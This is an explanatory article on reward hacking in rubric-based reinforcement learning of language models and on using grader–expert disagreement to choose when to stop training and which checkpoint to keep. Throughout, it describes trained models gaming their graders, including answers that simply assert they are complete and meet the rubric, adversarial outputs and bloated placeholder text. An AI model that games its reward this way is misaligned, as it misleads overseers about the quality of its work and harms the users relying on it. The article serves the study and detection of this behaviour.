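# Using grader–expert disagreement to stop reinforcement learning and choose a checkpoint

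## What is measured, and which decisions rest on it?

Tests can check whether a program works, but no similar test can settle whether a reply to a worried patient is good. For tasks like the second, developers often train language models by reinforcement learning against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A second model, the grader, scores each answer against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader makes mistakes, so training can end up rewarding answers that it wrongly scored highly. To find out whether the model is still improving, developers have to compare the grader's scores with judgments from a more reliable source, usually experts in the subject or a stronger AI model.

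Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older OpenAI model, as the grader. The run took about a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The grader's score rose until the end of training or very near it. Three much stronger models graded the same answers without influencing training, and their score peaked at step 250 of 475.

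### From criteria to a training signal

Every question has its own rubric. Criterion *k* has a weight *w*, and the grader returns a verdict *g* of 1 (met) or 0 (not met). When all the weights are positive, as in that run, the reward is the weighted fraction of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

An answer that meets criteria worth 6 points out of 10 earns 0.6. Some rubrics also list faults, with negative weights. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' general formula, an answer earns points for avoiding a fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical and other rubrics, instead uses a formula that deducts points when the fault appears.

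The usual update method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares answers to the same question. The model writes several answers (16 in the medical run), the grader scores them, and the software subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above the mean more probable and those below it less probable. A grader that is too generous by the same amount on every answer does no damage, because subtracting the mean removes the excess. But errors that favour some answers over others remain, and training amplifies them.

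At intervals the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model as it stands. KL distance measures how far a checkpoint has moved from the starting model. One samples answers *y* to a question *x* from the checkpoint and averages the logarithm of how much more probable they are now than at the start:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\log\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here π₀ is the starting model and πₜ is the checkpoint. Many runs penalise this distance to keep the model close to where it started, but the penalty can be too strong. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the strongest penalty held answers to about 4,100 characters, compared with 11,700 without it, but also eliminated about two-thirds of the gain in rubric score as measured by a separate AI judge.

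### Why the grading has to be redone

Developers check graders before training. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) compared five candidate graders on 40 answers from the untrained model, using the majority verdict of three frontier models as the reference. Mahmoud and colleagues ran a larger check on 1,000 medical questions. GPT-4o-mini seemed usable as a grader there, matching the majority of their three-model panel on 82.9% of criteria.

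But 82.9% is an average over answers from the *untrained* model, and training changes the answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models the grader's score as true quality, plus a bias that depends on the answer, plus noise. It defines reward hacking as a rise in average bias over training while average true quality stalls or falls. This can happen without any change to the grader, because a kind of answer that the grader scores too highly may be rare at first and become common as training rewards it.

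*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers the cleanest measurement of the shift because it kept the judges, questions and criteria the same across models. Two AI judges graded answers against roughly 8,000 criteria written by physicians. For 27.5% of the criteria, the judge from the training grader's family passed the untrained model's answers and the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected them. For three trained models, the figure was 44 to 46%.

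Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the grader had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate, their term for the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected, rose from 39% to 65% over the medical run. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, which had matched the panel on 92.1% of criteria before training, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. The check before training therefore separated a weak grader from a strong one, but it could not predict the weak grader's error rate a few hundred steps later.

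The remedy is to grade again, on-policy. Each checkpoint under review answers a fixed set of questions, and both the grader and the reference judge these new answers, because old answers reflect an earlier version of the model. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 held-out questions every 25 steps. For their medical runs in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues used 1,000 questions every 20 steps, from a benchmark that shares no questions with the training set. When people do the re-grading, they should not know which checkpoint produced each answer. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), the three authors rated 150 responses from 11 models for harm without knowing the model, the training step or the AI judge's score.

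### Agreement and gap

Agreement is the share of criteria on which grader and expert give the same verdict. The gap is the mean grader score minus the mean expert score on the same answers. One measure can improve while the other worsens.

One rubric in Yang and colleagues' training data is for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers. It has 16 criteria. The example here uses only four, with equal weights and invented verdicts on two answers, one from an early checkpoint and one from a late one.

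| Criterion | Early: grader | Early: expert | Late: grader | Late: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the usual range, 1 to 4 years | met | met | met | met |
| Puts the peak at 2 to 3 years | met | not met | met | not met |
| Says it is much rarer after age 5 | not met | met | met | not met |
| Links the risk to lax ligaments | met | met | met | met |
| **Score** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

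Agreement is 50% both times. The gap is zero for the early answer and 0.50 for the late one. In the early answer the grader made one false credit (it passed a criterion that the expert failed) and one missed credit (it failed a criterion that the expert passed). Both lower agreement, but in the gap they cancel. If *F* is the share of criteria with false credits and *M* the share with missed credits, then with equal weights:

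$$\text{agreement} = 1-(F+M), \qquad \text{gap} = F-M$$

False and missed credits offset each other in real data. In Mahmoud and colleagues' check before training, GPT-4o-mini had 10.3% false credits and 6.8% missed credits, a gap of 3.5 points if every criterion counts equally. GPT-5-mini, another candidate grader, had 7.7% and 1.4%, a gap of 6.3 points. Choosing by the gap alone would favor GPT-4o-mini, even though it made nearly twice as many mistakes.

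Late in training, false and missed credits cancel each other much less. Yang and colleagues broke down the answers of an 8-billion-parameter medical model at step 600. GPT-4o-mini, the training grader, passed 87.7% of criteria, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge, passed 48.7%. False credits (*F*) made up 41.5% of criteria and missed credits (*M*) 2.5%, which gives a gap of 39 points and agreement of 56%. The imbalance makes sense, since false credits increase the reward and missed credits don't. It is safest to log *F* and *M* separately and compute the gap and agreement from them.

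The size of a gap also depends on the choice of reference. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the untrained medical model 54.1 points on the physicians' criteria and another AI judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave it 33.7, although the two ranked eleven models in nearly the same order. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret only the gap's growth (the divergence), not its size. A fixed bias in either judge shifts all of that judge's scores by the same amount, so it cannot make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. They concede that a reference judge could produce this pattern if its errors changed along with the answers. Whether a given loss of agreement means worse answers depends on what the grader and the expert disagree about.

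### Halting and selection

A team uses these measurements to decide when to stop the run and which saved checkpoint to keep. The team has to decide whether to stop while training is still under way, so at step 300 it has only the data up to that point and must guess whether a dip is the start of a decline or an unlucky sample. It chooses the checkpoint after the run, when it can see the whole trajectory and has time to collect more grades on the few serious candidates.

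Stopping too late and stopping too early also have different consequences. Stopping too late wastes computing time and expert hours, but the team still has the better model if it kept its checkpoints. Stopping too early forgoes further improvement, and the team won't see what it missed unless it resumes the run. Yang and colleagues resumed training from saved checkpoints, and the reference judge's scores at the point of resumption matched to within 0.7 points.

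The last checkpoint of a run need not be the one released, whether the run was halted or completed. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for rubric grading, describes a 50-step training run. The researchers had an AI judge score ten checkpoints against rubrics on 81 held-out prompts, and they reported the highest scorer, step 25. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the grader score would have led to a checkpoint at or next to the end, but the panel's score led to step 250.

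Selection can only choose among saved checkpoints. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* saved one every 50 steps. By the first checkpoint, the model's score on the physicians' criteria, as graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9. If a better model existed at step 20, it was not saved and cannot be selected.

### Experts, reference judges and gold rewards

Only qualified people can supply the expert score, and they are slow, which limits what teams ask of them. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the starting model as grader. They kept human experts for the final evaluation because experts are expensive and slow. In a study that took 225 hours, machine-learning experts compared the trained model's plans with the starting model's and preferred the trained model's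 for 70% of the research goals. This is good evidence that the run as a whole helped, but it cannot show whether a checkpoint from halfway would have been better, because the experts compared only the starting and finished models.

Most published trajectories therefore come from reference judges, stronger AI models that take no part in training. Yang and colleagues' judge costs 20 times as much as their grader, too much for every training answer but affordable every 20 steps. (They call it a "gold judge" but add that it is not ground truth.) Such a judge can track a whole run, but its agreement with experts has to be tested separately, and the tests so far are modest. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field, using macro-F1, which averages accuracy on passed and failed criteria so that a judge cannot do well by passing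 everything. Panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100, only slightly above GPT-4o-mini, the grader they were meant to check, which scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The answers in the test also came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the panel was not compared with experts on answers from a model that had learned to get high scores from a grader. The objection to trusting a grader's score from before training therefore also applies to the panel, though less strongly.

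Gold rewards avoid the problem because researchers define them as the truth. Wang and colleagues treated an AI judge's score as the true score and built the training reward by adding 0.5 whenever an answer showed a planted feature, such as praising itself. The average gap between the two is then exactly half the share of answers with that feature, and the researchers can identify the range of training steps in which hacking began. Researchers can use such experiments to test a stopping rule against a known answer. Much of the evidence on overoptimization, the stage at which further gains in grader score lower the true score, also comes from them. But they cannot show that real graders, with many tangled biases, fail in the same way. A gold reward can also be a poor measure of quality. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), some models earned high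 scores from the "gold-standard judge" by learning to write adversarial outputs.

### How far experts agree with one another

Expert grades are also noisy, which limits how closely any grader can match them. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physician verdicts from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. Physicians split on 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had two graders. On a split case, any verdict matches one physician and contradicts the other, so even an ideal grader could match only about 89% of the individual labels. Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would barely help, since differences between individuals accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. Choosing better questions might help somewhat, because physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or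 was ambiguous, and on 13.2% where it raised no uncertainty.

A majority vote among experts is a steadier reference than a single expert's verdict. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader matched the majority of three physicians with a macro-F1 of 0.930, while single physicians averaged 0.904 against a reference built from their colleagues' verdicts. Because the two references differ, these figures do not prove that the grader is better than a physician, but the physicians' average helps in interpreting the grader's score. *ClinConsensus* (2026) provides a similar baseline from two independent groups of physicians who graded the same answers.

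Agreement between experts limits how closely a grader can match them, and that limit can change during a training run. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones, though part of that pattern is arithmetic. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports a related effect in rankings of clinical notes. As the notes improved, scores bunched near the maximum and clinicians agreed less about the order. A model's answers may be borderline at one stage of training and bunched near the maximum score at another, and grader–expert agreement could then fall by several points without the grader getting any worse. Having two experts grade part of every checkpoint's sample would reveal this, because their agreement with each other would fall at the same time.

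## What have experiments with a known true reward shown about when to stop?

The early evidence that training can go on too long came from human judges. In 2020 an OpenAI team trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. People compared pairs of summaries, and the team used their choices to train a reward model, a network that gives any text a single score. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the summariser to score highly. They made several versions with KL penalties of different strengths, so that some stayed close to the starting model and others drifted further from it. People then compared each version's summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation produced summaries that people liked better, but with more, people liked the summaries less even as the reward model's scores kept rising.

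Each point on such a curve requires a new round of human judgments, and neighbouring points differ only slightly. This makes it hard to locate the peak, let alone find a formula for it.

### Replacing the judges with a model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. On those labels they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time and measured how the gold reward changed.

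The experiments used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-*n*. Best-of-*n* involves no training. The model writes *n* answers, and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. A larger *n* means harder optimisation, and the KL distance depends only on *n*, through the formula log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. For *n* = 1,000 that is about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL distance when the logarithm is natural).

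One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a confused sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, a decent answer that scored 0.55. Gold scores on single questions vary erratically like this, and only the average over many questions gave a smooth curve, which rose and then fell.

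Write *d* for the square root of the KL distance and *R* for the gain in gold reward over the starting model. Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Each method and each proxy has its own α and β. Roughly, α measures how much the true reward improves per unit of distance, and β measures how fast that rate falls as distance grows. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still fitted at 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it probably fails near the start of training, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

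Why does the gold reward fall at all? Random error in the proxy would not be enough. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, this much true quality:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy reward is real. The gap between proxy and true reward keeps growing, but the true reward keeps improving too, so stopping would be a mistake. For the true reward to peak and then fall, there must be some other kind of error. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it when answers are already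 too long. In a real run, a widening gap is therefore normal from early on and doesn't by itself show that the model has started to get worse.

### What it costs to miss the peak

The peak is where the slope of the curve reaches zero. For best-of-*n* the slope is α − 2β*d*, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

and the gain there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log *d* − β, which gives

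$$d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1\right)$$

with a gain of β*d*\*. Take α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, values invented for illustration. The reinforcement-learning curve then peaks at *d*\* = e² ≈ 7.4, a KL distance of about 55, with a gain of 1.48.

To see the cost of stopping elsewhere, put *d* = *c* × *d*\* into the reinforcement-learning formula and divide by the gain at the peak. Both α and β cancel:

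$$\frac{R(c\,d^*)}{R(d^*)} = c\,(1-\log c)$$

So the same proportions hold for every proxy that follows the formula.

| Distance, as a multiple of the peak distance | KL distance in the example | Share of the peak gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 31 | 97% |
| 1 | 55 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 123 | 89% |
| 2 | 218 | 61% |
| 3 | 491 | −30% |

Stopping at half the peak distance keeps about 85% of the peak gain. Going to double the peak distance keeps about 61%, roughly the same as stopping at a quarter of it. At three times the peak distance, the model is worse than before training. Best-of-*n* is more sensitive to missing the peak. At *c* times the peak distance, the share of the gain kept is *c*(2 − *c*), so doubling the distance removes the whole gain.

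These proportions also roughly apply to training steps. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so *d* is roughly proportional to steps. If the true score peaks at step 200, the model should have about 85% of the peak gain at step 100 and about 61% at step 400.

The asymmetry applies to the checkpoint a team ships, so training too long hurts the shipped model only if the team can't tell which saved checkpoint was better or ships the last one by habit.

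### Forecasting the peak from early checkpoints

Small errors in α/β produce larger errors in the predicted peak, because *d*\* depends exponentially on that ratio. This limits how accurately one can calculate where to stop by having experts grade two or three early checkpoints and solving for α and β. With α/β = 3, as in the example, a 10% overestimate of the ratio puts the predicted peak 35% too far out, and a 10% underestimate puts it 26% too near.

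Errors of that size are easy to make. Suppose a team measures the true gain at *d* = 2 and *d* = 4, well short of the peak at 7.4. Perfect measurements would give 0.92 and 1.29, from which the team could recover α and β exactly. But if the second measurement were 5% too high, the team would estimate the peak at 10.0, and if it were 5% too low, at 5.8. An error of 5% here is 0.065, about one standard error for an average over 300 answers whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.

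The curve is flat near its peak, so a team that stopped at the wrong point because of a 10% error in α/β would still keep about 95% of the possible gain. A 25% overestimate would leave it with only 53%, and an estimate from two early measurements could easily be that far off.

The choice of formula matters as much as the noise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, extended the work to methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They had no gold reward, so they used GPT-4 as a reference judge and counted how often it preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, but so did the best-of-*n* formula, a quadratic in *d*. Fitting that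 quadratic to the two perfect measurements above gives a peak at 4.3 instead of 7.4, and the team could not tell from the early data which estimate was right.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that performance can peak very early. When they let their models move far from the starting model, the models usually did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then declined.

Reusing the peak from an earlier run might be a safer shortcut. Gao and colleagues found some evidence for this when language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance against the same proxy, though they compared only these two sizes. But a stopping point found with one grader is a poor guide to a run with a better one. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant across proxy sizes while β shrank as the proxy grew, and *d*\* is very sensitive to β. Lowering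 β from 0.2 to 0.15 in the example moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 and doubles the gain.

A KL limit chosen for one optimisation method also may not suit another, because reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-*n* to reach the same proxy score. Some of the model's change during training may also be unrelated to the reward.

### Does a KL penalty do the stopping?

To test whether a penalty on KL distance could stop training in the right place without anyone watching for the peak, Gao and colleagues repeated one reinforcement-learning run with penalties of different strengths. At any given distance, the gold reward was the same with or without a penalty, but penalised runs settled at a shorter distance. The penalty was in effect a form of early stopping, and choosing its strength still required knowing where to stop.

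At the same KL distance, penalised runs had a higher proxy score than runs without a penalty, but their gold reward was no better. The gap between proxy and gold was therefore wider, so a limit on the gap that suits a run without a penalty could stop a penalised run too soon.

The researchers warned that the result might depend heavily on hyperparameters (training settings). In the comments under leogao's post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, which announced the paper, one reader found it shocking that the two kinds of run could produce different models with the same gold reward. The reader argued that this should not hold for a very good proxy, because whatever raises such a proxy's score should also raise the gold score. The reply was only a guess that penalised runs take many more steps to cover the same distance, and that the extra steps "do something weird", perhaps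 by exploiting the proxy further.

The claim that a penalty is equivalent to early stopping rested on curves that overlapped in a plot. Another reader asked whether anyone had quantified the equivalence, or checked how similar a penalised model was to one stopped early at the same distance, but nobody had the second comparison to hand. The effect had not appeared with some other hyperparameters, though it had appeared again in other environments. The finding is a reason not to rely on a penalty, but it doesn't establish that penalties are useless.

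Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that recent training recipes drop the penalty when fixed rules check the answers, because it slows learning. They consider dropping it risky when a reward model or an AI judge supplies the reward. One of their runs illustrates this risk. They trained a small model on school mathematics problems, with a slightly larger model as the judge. The true reward was known because the answers could be checked. It collapsed during training as the model learned to fool the judge, even though the judge had been given the correct answers.

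*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the more general objection that a KL penalty limits the damage a bad proxy can do but doesn't improve the proxy. This fits Gao and colleagues' observation that, in their setting, the penalty changed how far the model moved along the curve but didn't change the curve itself.

### AI judges as the proxy

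Gao and colleagues used proxies that returned only a number, whereas *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied judges that write out a verdict, as a rubric grader does. These judges picked the better of two stories, and a model learned creative writing from their choices. The gold evaluator was a larger, 32-billion-parameter judge that the researchers had trained on Reddit votes. They converted its preferences into Elo ratings, which chess uses to rank players from game results.

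In one run, a writing model trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached a peak gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. The judge had been specially trained and reasoned before each verdict. With the same judge without the special training, the writing model had a lower peak but a rating of 542 at step 460. Comparing the judges at the end of training would therefore have favored the one without special training, even though the trained judge was clearly better with a good stopping point.

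A judge's accuracy before training didn't reliably predict the peak gold score either. At every size, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold evaluator more often on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that answered immediately. But the judges that answered immediately produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause.

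The gold evaluator is also a weaker standard than its name suggests. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but nobody measured how well it matched human taste on stories the trained models wrote. A limited follow-up by Raychev and colleagues with a different learned judge was inconclusive. The ratings are good evidence that an AI judge can stop being useful partway through training, but weaker evidence about which judge produces better writing.

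### How much feedback the proxy has seen

In the 2022 formulas, α and β have to be measured. The formulas don't predict how far a team can optimize with a given amount of preference data, and Gao and colleagues found no clean pattern in that relationship. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) supplied one. It models the quality of possible answers to a question as a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and finds two limits on how much a proxy can improve a model.

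A model's KL distance from its start limits how much reward it can gain. At a distance of *K*, the gain is at most σ√(2*K*). For example, picking the best of *N* random answers corresponds to a KL distance of about log *N* and gains about σ√(2 log *N*).

The other comes from data. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* different answers and carries no information about the rest. If a share *p* of all answers is relevant to the question at hand, the most one can hope for is to find the best of roughly 2*pM* answers. The lower limit decides the gain Δ:

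$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once *K* passes the logarithm, increasing it further doesn't raise the attainable gain and increases the potential harm from the proxy's errors. So the distance a team allows should grow only slowly, with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With *p* = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the useful *K* from 7.6 to 14.5 and the maximum gain by 38%.

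To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log *M*, 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. The two logarithmic forms are therefore hard to tell apart for that proxy, but √(log *M*) had a clearer advantage for the larger ones. When the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, the pattern was the same but the fit was looser.

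Aouad and colleagues didn't train any language models against these proxies. They used best-of-*N* and policy tilting, a calculation that reweights a fixed pool of answers in favour of those with high proxy scores, as an idealised reinforcement-learning run with a KL penalty would. Real reinforcement learning uses KL distance much less efficiently, so a figure such as 14.5 nats would be a bad limit for an actual run. The qualitative advice that more feedback justifies going further, but only a little, is more likely to transfer. They leave tests with policy training and human preferences to future work.

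### From gold rewards to expert grades

A gold reward is quick enough to compute for every answer. Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions, just over a million in all. At five minutes an answer, experts would need about 87,000 hours to grade them. A team using expert grades can expect a handful of points along the curve, each with a wide margin of error.

A gold model also gives the same answer the same score every time, whereas experts' scores vary. The noisy-label test is weak evidence that this variation is harmless, because its noise was in the proxy's training data and a noiseless gold model still measured the result. When experts re-grade checkpoints, the measurement itself is noisy.

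These experiments differ most from rubric grading in how the grader is made. Their proxies learned from the gold reward's own labels, so one can count the comparisons and ask how far training can rely on them. A team that gives an off-the-shelf language model a rubric has no such count to use as *M* in the formula. It could count the expert verdicts it used to improve the rubric or the grader's instructions, but neither the theorem nor the experiments cover that case. Gao and colleagues' formulas also allow the true score to fall without limit, while a rubric score with positive weights must stay between 0 and 1, so the formulas must fail at some distance from the peak.

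The main limitation Gao and colleagues name is that people's labels may not capture what people want. An experiment that starts from a gold model can't detect this mismatch, and leogao suggested that most of the difficulty could plausibly lie in it. Experts who grade strictly by the rubric would have a similar problem, since they would miss whatever the rubric leaves out.

A team can reasonably borrow the general shape of the curve, since the panel's score also rose and fell in the medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues. The shape can help a team decide which checkpoints to grade when expert time is scarce. Suppose experts grade only steps 50, 100, 200 and 400. The best of those four checkpoints keeps at least 94% of the possible gain if the reinforcement-learning formula holds, the peak lies between steps 50 and 400, and the grades are accurate. Grading every 25 steps would then add little.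 A peak before the first graded checkpoint is a bigger danger than wide spacing between checkpoints.

When the grades can't distinguish two of these checkpoints, the earlier one is the safer choice. A team that ships step 200 when the true peak is at step 100 keeps 61% of the gain, while a team that ships step 100 when the peak is at step 200 keeps 85%.

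## How should a gain in reward be weighed against a loss of agreement?

Late in a run the grader score is often still rising while agreement with experts falls, so a team has to decide whether the extra reward is worth the lost agreement. Rearranging the definition of the gap gives most of the answer:

$$\text{expert score} = \text{grader score} - \text{gap}$$

From one checkpoint to the next, the expert score changes by the rise in the grader score minus the rise in the gap. If the grader score rises by 10 points and the gap by 6, the expert score rises by 4. If the gap instead rises by 12, the expert score falls by 2. The expert score therefore peaks when the gap begins to grow faster than the grader score, which may be long after agreement starts to fall.

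Agreement has a looser link to quality. Combining this identity with the equal-weight formulas for agreement and the gap gives the following, where *M* is again the share of criteria with missed credits:

$$\text{expert score} = \text{grader score} + \text{agreement} - 1 + 2M$$

If *M* stays constant, each point of lost agreement cancels one point of gain in grader score. But *M* tends to shrink during training, because training favours answers that the grader passes. When *M* shrinks, the expert score ends up slightly lower than a one-for-one exchange would give.

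### A worked example

Suppose a grader and a group of experts judge 1,000 equally weighted criteria at each of three checkpoints. The counts here are invented.

| Checkpoint | Credited by grader | Wrongly credited | Missed | Grader score | Gap | Expert score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 50 | 30 | 50% | 2 points | 48% | 92% |
| B | 650 | 150 | 20 | 65% | 13 points | 52% | 83% |
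| C | 720 | 250 | 10 | 72% | 24 points | 48% | 74% |

At B, for instance, the experts reject 150 of the grader's 650 credits and add 20 that it missed, which leaves 520. Agreement falls by 9 points from A to B and again from B to C, but the expert score rises by 4 points in the first step and falls by 4 in the second. The gap between the grader and expert scores grows by 11 points in each step. The expert score moves in different directions because the grader score rises by 15 points in the first step and by only 7 in the second.

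A team that required 85% agreement would reject B, the best of the three, and ship A.

B is better than A even though 100 of its 150 extra credits are false. A false credit raises the grader score without lowering the expert score, because the answer usually failed that criterion before too. The expert score falls only when answers stop meeting criteria they used to meet. That happens between B and C, where the number of criteria the experts accept drops from 520 to 480.

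Models with similar grader scores can have very different gaps between grader and expert. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two models trained on science rubrics. Before reinforcement learning, the first had imitated finished answers from a larger model that could see the rubric, and the second had practised on its own answers with that larger model guiding each word. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the grader, Qwen3-32B, gave the first model 0.830 and the second 0.894. Many of the first model's answers simply claimed to be good. The grader gave full marks to one that stated its derivation was complete and met the rubric.

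The researchers searched for such phrases and flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers and 1.7% of the second's. The same judge then regraded the flagged answers with instructions to ignore such claims. The scores became 0.404 and 0.889, which differed from the original scores by 43 points for the first model and less than 1 for the second. Because the reference was the same grader with stricter instructions, it would have repeated any other mistakes the grader makes. In the paper's final comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded under similar instructions and gave the two methods much closer scores, 0.815 and 0.829 for the larger of two model sizes.

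### Two runs that went past the peak

Yang and colleagues followed both scores through two whole runs of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, one on medical rubrics and one on science rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the reference judge, and no experts took part. (Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy that drops random criteria from the reward, but these two runs did not use it.)

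The medical benchmark was HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the grader's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. Subtracting the final gap from the grader's final score gives a final reference score of about 28%, roughly 3 points below its peak. If the gap was 29 points at that peak, the grader's score then rose by about 12 points and the gap by 15.

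The science run did much worse. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, the reference score reached 67.5% near step 200, then fell about 22 points by step 600.

The size of the gap would not have shown which run's reference score had fallen further. Between steps 400 and 600, the gap averaged 40 points in medicine and 37 in science, while the reference score averaged 3 points below its peak in medicine and 17 points below it in science. A limit of 38 points on the gap would have ruled out the medicine run and allowed the science run, which had lost far more. Runs with models of 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters showed the same contrast, with average losses of 4 to 5 points in medicine and 16 to 22 in science.

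Can one trust the reference judge's decline? Write the reference score at step *t* as true quality *q* plus the judge's bias *b*. Between steps *s* and *t* it changes by

$$(q_t-q_s)+(b_t-b_s)$$

With a fixed bias the second bracket is zero, so a falling score means falling quality.

But the bias may change along with the model's writing. Claude would only have to grade about 3 points more harshly after step 240 to account for the medical decline, which is easy to imagine. The science decline would need a shift of about 22 points, which is much harder to believe, though the answers did change a lot. Late in the science run, every answer hit the length limit, and most of the text was repeated headers and placeholder lists. Experts would probably mark such answers down too, but no experts graded them.

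Judges' errors do drift in this way. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used three AI judges to grade an untrained medical model and the versions trained from it against physicians' criteria. A judge from the training grader's family scored the trained models 8.2 points below the untrained one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from another family, scored them 28.1 points below, and GPT-5.6-luna 19.3. The difference between the first two judges' scores grew from 24 points on the untrained model to 44 on the trained ones, so the errors of at least one judge must have changed with the model. All three judges scored the trained models lower, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size. A reference judge from outside the grader's family is safer, because a related judge can share the grader's mistakes and make the gap look smaller than it is.

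### When most new credits are false

The exploitation rate of Mahmoud and colleagues focuses on what the model has just learned, so it might seem a better guide than the gap. For criterion *k*, let *N* be 1 if the grader's credit is new since the previous checkpoint, and let *J* be 1 if the whole reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rejects the criterion. Otherwise each is 0. With rubric weights *w*,

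$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

If newly credited criteria carry 40 points of weight and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 26 of those points, the exploitation rate is 65%. A criterion that splits the panel does not count as exploited, so Mahmoud and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound.

Four training runs started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and differed only in their questions (medical or science) and their grader (weak or strong).

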